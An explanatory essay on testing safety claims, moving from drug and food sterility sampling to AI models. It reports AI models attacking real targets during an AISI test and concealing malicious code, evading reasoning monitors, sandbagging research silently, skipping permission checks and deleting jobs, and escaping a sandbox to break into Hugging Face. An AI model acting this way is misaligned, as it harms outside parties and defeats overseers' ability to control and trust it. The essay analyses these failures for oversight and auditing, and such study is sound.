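This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients with a new operation and not yet seen a disaster. In the drug trial, the upper limit is 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, about 2,000 of the first two million patients would suffer liver failure. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need a trial of three million people with no cases of liver failure.

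*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as a best guess, even out of caution, can lead to errors in later calculations. It recommends combining the trial with whatever else is known. If 20 chemically similar drugs have never damaged anyone's liver, the true risk is probably far below one in 1,000. But that extra confidence comes from the other drugs, so a critic can reasonably ask how similar they are.

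An independent auditor can confirm that 3,000 people took the drug and that the company reported every illness. This makes the trial's upper limit on the risk, one in 1,000, trustworthy, but does not lower it. A second trial of the same size that also found no harm would lower it to one in 2,000.

### Twenty vials

To test an injectable drug for sterility, a laboratory opens some vials and tries to grow microbes from the contents. Opened vials can't be sold, so the sample is small. If 1% of a batch is contaminated, a sample of 20 vials has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing only clean ones.

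| Share of vials contaminated | Chance that a test of 20 vials finds any |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

In its guidance for makers of sterile drugs, the FDA warns that a batch of 10,000 vials with ten contaminated ones would pass a 20-vial sterility test 98% of the time. The laboratory would have to open about 2,600 vials, more than a quarter of the batch, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

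### Contaminated infusion fluids

In October 1970 a hospital told the CDC about five cases of blood poisoning in patients on intravenous drips. The fluid came from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45% of the infusion fluid sold in the United States. More hospitals reported cases, and in January 1971 the FDA examined the sterility tests and control records at Abbott's two plants. It found no deficiencies, according to a 1976 GAO report.

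Those tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem. The official sampling scheme at the time missed 98% of batches in which 1% of bottles were contaminated, according to a 1997 note on CDC's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971). When the CDC examined 1,825 bottles, it found the outbreak bacteria in the fluid of 13, or 0.7%. Abbott's North Carolina plant also took its samples right after sterilization, before the bottles went through several more production steps.

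In March the CDC showed that bacteria in the bottle caps could get into the fluid, and FDA inspectors went back to look at the whole process. They listed 147 questionable conditions and practices at the Illinois plant. In North Carolina they found that the water used to cool sterilized bottles had far exceeded Abbott's own limit for bacteria at least 25 times since June 1970. The inspectors found more than they had in January partly because they now knew there was a problem, but the water readings had been on file for months.

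Abbott recalled the fluids on March 22. Hospitals had linked the fluids to 412 cases, including 50 in patients who died, though FDA officials cautioned that this did not prove the fluids had caused any particular death. The 1997 note cites estimates of 2,000 to 8,000 infections nationwide.

A second company, Cutter Laboratories, began using a new sterilization cycle at its Tennessee plant in September 1972 without proving that it worked. Hospitals linked four deaths and nine injuries to the plant's fluids. The FDA concluded that no one could be sure the fluids were safe under the plant's production conditions, and Cutter recalled everything the plant had made.

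### Proving that the process works

These outbreaks led the FDA to propose manufacturing rules for infusion fluids in 1976. The agency later withdrew the proposal, but according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2018) it established formal requirements for validating critical processes such as sterilization. The FDA soon expected validation for other drugs too. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* explains that quality "cannot be adequately assured merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing".

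A manufacturer validates a process by showing in experiments that it reliably gives an acceptable product. For a sterilizer, engineers work out the temperature and time needed, place thermometers and heat-resistant spores among the bottles, including where the load heats most slowly, and check that repeated runs kill the spores. In routine production, staff record the temperature and time for every load and investigate any departure from the validated range. If the company changes the cycle or the bottle, it has to consider whether the original experiment still applies.

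This gives an auditor much more evidence. A sterility test covers 20 vials, but a temperature record covers the whole load, and an auditor can read the records of hundreds of loads in a day. The records still have to be true, and Ranbaxy's were not.

By 1997 the United States had seen no further large national outbreak from infusion fluids contaminated during manufacture. Validation was not the only reason, because sterility testing and hospital surveillance also improved. Smaller failures continued. Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *An Outbreak of Enterobacter Cloacae Bloodstream Infections* (1998) reports that investigators that year traced bloodstream infections at a hospital to unopened syringes of supposedly sterile saline, and that the manufacturer recalled its saline products nationwide.

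### HACCP and a bottle of apple juice

The food industry reached a similar answer by way of the space programme. In 1959 the food company Pillsbury began developing meals for astronauts, who could not afford food poisoning in a capsule. Stier and Sperber (2009), in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP*, recount that manufacturers had to test so much of the food that little remained to eat. NASA already required its engineers to identify the points where a spacecraft system could fail. Pillsbury's microbiologist Howard Bauman and NASA's Paul Lachance applied the same method to food. The result was Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP), which now has seven steps. In a plant that makes apple juice, they might go like this:

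1. **Analyse the hazards.** The plant lists what could make its juice dangerous. One hazard is *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. In 1996 a brand of apple cider in Connecticut infected 14 people, seven of whom went to hospital, according to FDA (1998).
2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the steps where the plant can prevent or remove a hazard. For bacteria, the obvious one is the pasteurizer, which heats the juice.
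3. **Set critical limits.** The plant might require at least 160°F (71°C) for six seconds.
4. **Monitor.** Instruments record the temperature and how fast the juice flows through the heater.
5. **Correct.** If the temperature drops too low, workers reheat the juice or throw it away.
6. **Verify.** Staff check the plant's thermometer against a more accurate one and confirm that the system works as planned.
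7. **Keep records.** The plant files its plan, readings and corrections, and FDA inspectors may read and copy them.

An inspector should independently check the plant's list of hazards. FDA's *Juice HACCP Regulator Training* has inspectors do their own hazard analysis as well as evaluate the plant's. They then check the plan, whether workers follow it, and the records. Jenny Scott, an FDA adviser quoted in NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, said records give inspectors a better idea of whether a plant keeps its process under control between visits.

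Scott also said that HACCP's benefits are hard to quantify, because officials became better at detecting outbreaks as plants became better at preventing them. Stier and Sperber attribute most of the remaining failures to poor cleaning and other lapses in basic practices, rather than to HACCP itself. That is a fair defense of the method, but customers are still exposed to those failures. A juice plant with a perfect pasteurizer record can still contaminate the juice afterwards with a dirty filling machine.

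### A safety margin

The temperature limit for juice has a large safety margin. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), the federal juice rule, requires treatment to cut the number of dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, a "5-log reduction". The plant must achieve this for the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in its juice. If a bottle starts with ten such bacteria, the chance that any survive is about one in 10,000.

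A laboratory can show this without testing 30,000 ordinary bottles. It can add ten million bacteria to a sample, heat it and count the survivors. If 100 remain, the treatment has achieved a 100,000-fold reduction. The laboratory can apply this result to lightly contaminated juice because, at a given temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of bacteria each second, however many there are.

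The same reasoning supports claims about sterile drugs that no sterility test could support. Suppose a sealed bottle starts with 100 live spores, and each minute in a sterilizer kills 90% of those still alive. After two minutes, an average of one live spore remains, and after eight minutes, about one bottle in a million still contains one.

Heat would damage some drugs, so their makers have to fill sterile containers under sterile conditions rather than heat the filled containers. The FDA once argued that even the best sterile filling could be validated only to a contamination rate of one unit in 1,000, according to PDA Letter, an industry publication. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need to fill 3,000 trial units with no contamination to support that figure.

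### What process checks and safety margins assume

Both methods depend on somebody identifying the hazard first. A HACCP plan would have kept tara flour out of Daily Harvest's crumbles only if somebody had thought to question whether the flour was safe.

They also assume a known link between the process and the harm. In December 1972 Cutter asked the FDA how to judge the water that cooled its sterilized bottles, because the industry had no standard. The FDA replied that the water had to be sterile but gave no microbiological specification. Cutter later wanted to exclude fluids made after December 28 from its recall because it had begun testing the incoming water then, but the FDA refused. Without a limit, Cutter could not use the test results to tell safe bottles from unsafe ones, and investigators had linked injuries to fluid made after that date.

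Sometimes companies understand the hazard but have no effective step to control it. Juice can be pasteurized, but Stier and Sperber point out that no step as decisive exists for fresh produce or raw meat. A lettuce farm can keep its irrigation water clean and train its workers, but it can't heat the lettuce.

Finally, evidence about a process applies to future products only if nothing important changes. Abbott's outbreak began after a change that must have seemed minor. From about March 1970, the company gradually introduced a new liner for its bottle caps. The old liner contained a disc of natural red rubber that happened to kill the two kinds of bacteria behind the outbreak. After sterilization, cooling drew bacteria up into the caps, where the new liner let them survive. More heat in the sterilizer would not have helped, because the bacteria arrived afterwards.

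### Looking for harm after sale

Surveillance after sale requires less advance knowledge of the hazard, and it covers far more people than any trial. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases, while a million patients would include about 100.

Doctors discovered the danger of one kidney dialysis fluid only after it was on sale. Peritoneal dialysis removes waste and excess water by running fluid into the abdomen and draining it out. In 1959, Cutter began selling a dialysis fluid with 7% dextrose, a sugar that draws out water, and three competitors followed. The FDA did not ask the four companies to recall the 7% fluid until February 1973, after reports of serious reactions caused by rapid dehydration. The agency concluded that nothing justified selling a strength above 4.25%.

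No company had obtained FDA approval for the fluid. Hospitals had mixed dialysis fluids themselves for years, and the fluids were presumed safe because of that history. A proper trial might have exposed the problem, so the case is better evidence of how slow surveillance can be than of what trials miss.

Surveillance works only if doctors notice a harm, suspect the product and report it, and someone combines the reports. In the Abbott outbreak, most hospitals had only a few infected patients and realized later that they were part of it. The unusual bacteria helped investigators connect the cases. Even so, *The Role of Nationwide Nosocomial Infection Surveillance in Detecting Epidemic Bacteremia* found that reports already sent to the CDC had shown a persistent rise from July 1970, five months before anyone detected the outbreak. A heart attack or a common infection would have been much easier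 to overlook.

### Ten thousand tests and a billion uses

The rule of three applies to AI models as well as drugs. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will help with a dangerous request, and it refuses all 10,000 times. The upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Over a billion similar uses, that rate could lead to as many as 300,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, even zero, but the developer can't establish that from these tests alone. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

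The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the developer notices every failure. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If the software that grades the answers misses half the failures, the original limit doubles to 600,000 failures in a billion uses.

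Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Users may make requests that the developer never thought of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In either case, even a limit of 300,000 may be too low.

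## Which safety claims about advanced AI models are hard to test, and why?

Claims about how an AI model will behave are the hardest to test, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Claims about what a model cannot do are also hard to test, since a low score may come from a badly designed test rather than a lack of ability. It is much easier to check whether a developer's misuse filters are running. Yet at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the filters against biological weapons did not run on one stream of traffic for about eleven months.

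### Three claims and what would make them false

A capability claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models do not meet its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The claim is hard to test because no number of failed attempts to get a model to do the expert's part would prove it, although one convincing demonstration would disprove it.

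The wording of the threshold matters as much as the tests. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that its current models may give them significant uplift. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder for the company to say that its models were below the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

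A safeguard claim is a claim that a protection is in place and works. In May 2025, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* argued that its safeguards against weapons misuse "qualify for" the company's own standard. Such an argument depends on the filters running on all the traffic they should cover, with no stream left unfiltered.

A conduct claim is about what a model tends to do. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. One of its supporting claims is that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic defines misalignment as processing inside a model that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company trains the model on. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across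 a broad range of situations. In September, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6 Astra model was "less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions.

It is hard to say what would make Anthropic's rating false. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the claim does not specify a level of harm. Anthropic's definition also allows for misalignment that leaves no visible trace in what a model writes, and the reasonable person might need tools that do not exist yet to detect it. Catching a model sabotaging its work would count against the claim, but finding no sabotage supports it only to the extent that someone would have noticed any.

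### When a model fails a biology test

A model can fail a test of dangerous biology because it lacks the skill, or because the testers worded their requests badly, gave it poor software tools or stopped after a few attempts. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

In a drug trial, sloppy work usually hurts the company, which has to show that its drug has an effect. But a developer making a capability claim wants to show that its model makes little difference, and a small trial, inexpert users and missing tools all make that result more likely.

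The study closest to a clinical trial ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants were told only the goal of each task and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety filters, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

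The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. Nine successes are too few to establish that the models were useless. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

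Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

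The models had scored well on written biology tests, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. More experienced users might have got more help from the same models.

Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, and Mowshowitz considers it an advance worth several ordinary releases. Anthropic returned to the subject in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to the Greek news site myportal.gr, the company said that older models such as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had been far below the threshold for helping with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its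 current models.

In November Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher biology threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's September statement lends that doubt some support, because its assurance about the older models included a margin wide enough that a moderate error in the tests would not have mattered. Without that margin, the same error could lead to a wrong judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

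Some tests also become so easy that they can't distinguish a model from a much better one, because both get nearly everything right. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff for an earlier claim about automating research, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

### Eleven months without the biology filters

Anthropic's biology filters are classifiers, programs that scan a conversation and block it if it appears to help with a weapon. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

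The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. The log therefore stayed empty, as it would have if the filters had been running and found nothing.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026, someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

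After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

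That is fairly reassuring, especially since most of the conversations were short and Anthropic thinks a weapon would take weeks of repeated help. But the reassurance depends on Sonnet 5 having missed few harmful exchanges. If staff also read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would still allow for up to 133,000 harmful ones among the 133 million.

An auditor could have found the gap with existing methods. The auditor could have compared the number of exchanges on each route people use to reach the models with the number the filters had read. On this route, the comparison would have shown millions of exchanges, none of them read by the filters. Even more simply, the auditor could have sent a harmless message designed to trigger the filter and checked whether it got through.

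But the auditor would have needed a complete list of routes, and Anthropic did not have one. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open, and now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An auditor who accepted Anthropic's list could have missed the gap, just as the audit of the Veggie Booty plant missed its ingredient suppliers.

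Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "low", from "very low" in February. It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic had already learned of another problem on the contractor platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

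Even filters that are running may not stop a skilled attacker. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is much better at finding ways past filters than Anthropic's other sources. If so, Anthropic's own failure to find a way past a filter is weak evidence that none exists. Records can show whether a filter read a conversation, but they can't rule out an attack no one has tried yet.

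### An attack during a test

In late July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In ten runs, the models acted against real targets without permission. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

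In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, which it had mistaken for its target. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. AISI's security staff discovered the incident on July 28, when they noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

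The test was flawed. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it believes this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reported. The testers had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they thought alignment training made this unnecessary. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone in ordinary use. But the flaws do not excuse the attack, since ordinary users also set impossible tasks and forget to say what the model must not do.

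Another possible defence is that the model thought it was in an exercise where nobody could get hurt. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI described replaying the scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence against the defence, unless the model did not believe the testers.

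Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from the number of attacks alone whether Anthropic improved its models' conduct or the newer models were just better at recognizing a test.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The problem resembles that of announced factory inspections, except that a model can recognize a test without being told. Clues in the scenario may include an implausible company name or a password left in a convenient place.

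Suppose a model misbehaves in some real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in tests = rate in real use × share of tests that the model does not recognize

If testers run 3,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour at one in 1,000. But if the model recognized 90% of the tests as tests, only 300 are informative, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognized 99%, the limit is one in ten. More tests of the same kind help only in proportion to the share the model doesn't recognize, and nobody knows that share.

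An Anthropic experiment showed that a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model often cheated. When they presented the same tasks as an evaluation of cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Before this training, the same framing made no significant difference. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that the effect is possible but does not measure how common it is in models on sale.

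Researchers estimate evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned this much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also leaves more of its reasoning unwritten, so its true rate of evaluation awareness may be even higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this weakened its tests.

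Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the programs that monitor its reasoning, though mostly in tests where it was instructed to. Anthropic discovered that its training software had accidentally let the reasoning influence models' scores, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher scores. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such errors, then found more.

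In the August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its tests of their behavior. Mowshowitz objects that the problem is worse for a dangerous model, because a model with something to hide has the most reason to look out for tests. Evidence from well-behaved models will therefore underestimate how much a dangerous one could conceal. This objection seems right, and although it doesn't make such a model likely, it means that good test results should reduce the estimated risk by less than they appear to.

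Developers can also monitor models during real work, where there is no test to recognize. During the period covered by the August report, Anthropic's automated monitors read all the reasoning from its most common coding tools but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At the 0.2% rate, there is an 18% chance that the monitors read at least one exchange in a task with 100 exchanges. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

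In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave a model an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The model started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

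### Work that a model does badly without saying so

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary failure. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones without saying so, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they read its notebook. Mowshowitz defends the reluctance because the results could have been dangerous, but agrees that Claude should have refused openly.

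Testers could look for such underperformance by giving a model matched tasks and changing only the stated purpose. If a model completed 50% of coding tasks when told the work would make AI more capable, but 40% when told it was for safety research, the gap could easily be luck with 100 tasks for each purpose. With 1,000 independent tasks for each, a gap of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison also works only if testers already suspect what triggers the underperformance, because a model that underperformed equally on all research would get matching scores.

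Direct tests for sabotage have had mixed results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research in the four models they tested, though some often refused to help with safety work. In later simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Simulations can show that a model is capable of such conduct, but a model might recognize them as tests.

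Flaws in a model's conduct can weaken the evidence for other claims, including claims about its capabilities. If a model hides its ability on a biology test, its developer may conclude that it lacks the skill. Developers also use their models to produce safety evidence, as when Anthropic had Sonnet 5 search the contractors' conversations.

### Hidden facts, missing science and new versions

Some of these difficulties exist only because outsiders cannot see what the developer sees. Outsiders could not see the unfiltered traffic on Anthropic's own systems, or the weaknesses in its internal monitoring, which Anthropic describes only in the unpublished version of the August report. Anthropic also removed one incident entirely from the published version. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the section on misalignment, described that incident as among the most informative about how well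 aligned the models are. An auditor with access could read about the incident, but access would help less with the deleted jobs because nobody kept a record.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure how often a model recognizes tests, or whether a poor score reflects its full ability, so more access would not settle either question. Anthropic's staff already have far more access than any auditor is likely to get. According to the model's review, they still disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating, with senior people on both sides. Anthropic says it raised the rating because of uncertainty and thinks its arguments probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

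Even good evidence goes out of date when a new version of a model appears. The August report covers events up to July 15, ten days before AISI's tests began. Anthropic took the incident into account anyway, but had not yet seen the transcripts. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. When Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of that model. Behavior can change between versions. For example, GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

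Products built on the same model can also have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has broader filters. A test of the model's biology skills with the filters off applies to both products, while a test of Fable 5's filters does not show what a user could get from Mythos 5.

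## What could self-certification of AI safety claims establish?

A signed safety claim could establish what a developer is promising, which tests it relied on and who is responsible if the claim is false. Outsiders would still have to trust that the tests happened as described. System cards and risk reports are already a loose form of self-certification, since the developer runs the tests, judges the results and declares the risk acceptable. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required large developers to publish much of this material since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will do the same from January 1, 2027.

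### AI safety documents and GRAS

| | Food ingredient (GRAS) | AI model in California | AI model in New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress and the FDA | The developer | The developer |
| Who decides that the product meets it | The company | The developer | The developer |
| What the company must publish | Nothing | Its safety framework, and summaries of its risk assessments for each new model | The same |
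| Whom it must tell | Nobody | The state's emergency office, about serious incidents and risks from internal use | An office of the state's financial regulator, about the same things |
| What happens if the claim is false | The FDA can treat the food as adulterated | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

On paper, food companies have to meet a tougher standard than AI developers. A food company can't choose its own definition of "safe", and its evidence has to be public enough for outside experts to know about it. AI developers set their own danger thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did with its biology threshold. Much of their evidence is also private, so it would not support a conclusion of "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

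The AI laws require far more disclosure than the food rules do. Under a similar rule, Daily Harvest would have had to publish a summary of its safety assessment of tara flour before selling the crumbles, and anyone could have asked why it cited no studies.

### What the state laws require

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish, in a system card if it chooses, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

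SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about this risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law.

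Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run misuse filters on all outside traffic, and repeats the promise in its next report. But a setting has turned the filters off on one route, as happened at Anthropic. Nobody has lied, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking every route. The developer would also have committed a separate violation by failing to follow its own framework. The good-faith exception would not excuse that violation, because it covers only statements.

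The developer might not have to report the gap to the state, however. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
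- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A filter that was off for months without any known harm fits none of these. The public would not see the reports themselves, because they are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the emergency office will publish an anonymized annual summary.

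Employees may therefore be the best source of information about such gaps. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But unlike the law that the Ranbaxy whistleblower used, SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a share of the money recovered.

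The RAISE Act copies most of these rules, including the ban on false statements and its exception, but has no whistleblower section. In California, employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting. The RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must also register, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review their frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. New York's attorney general set up a unit for AI enforcement in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's law gives a company hacked by an AI model a right to sue, so the company would have to rely on other laws.

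### Model reports in the European Union

The European Union also leaves the main judgment to the developer. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to address large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to go ahead with a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories must go through the whole risk process before each major release or update. They then send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

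Officials can find omissions in a model report without running any tests. Each report has to describe how the developer intends the model to behave, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests comparing that description with the company's advertisements and evaluations. If a company advertises a model for laboratory work but its report doesn't explain how the model should handle dangerous biology requests, an official could ask for that explanation.

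The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In late August it sent its first formal questions, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

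The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organizations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

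*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was still gathering information and had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and say they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is preparing secure test environments so that it can examine models itself.

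### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The company had announced in July that its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

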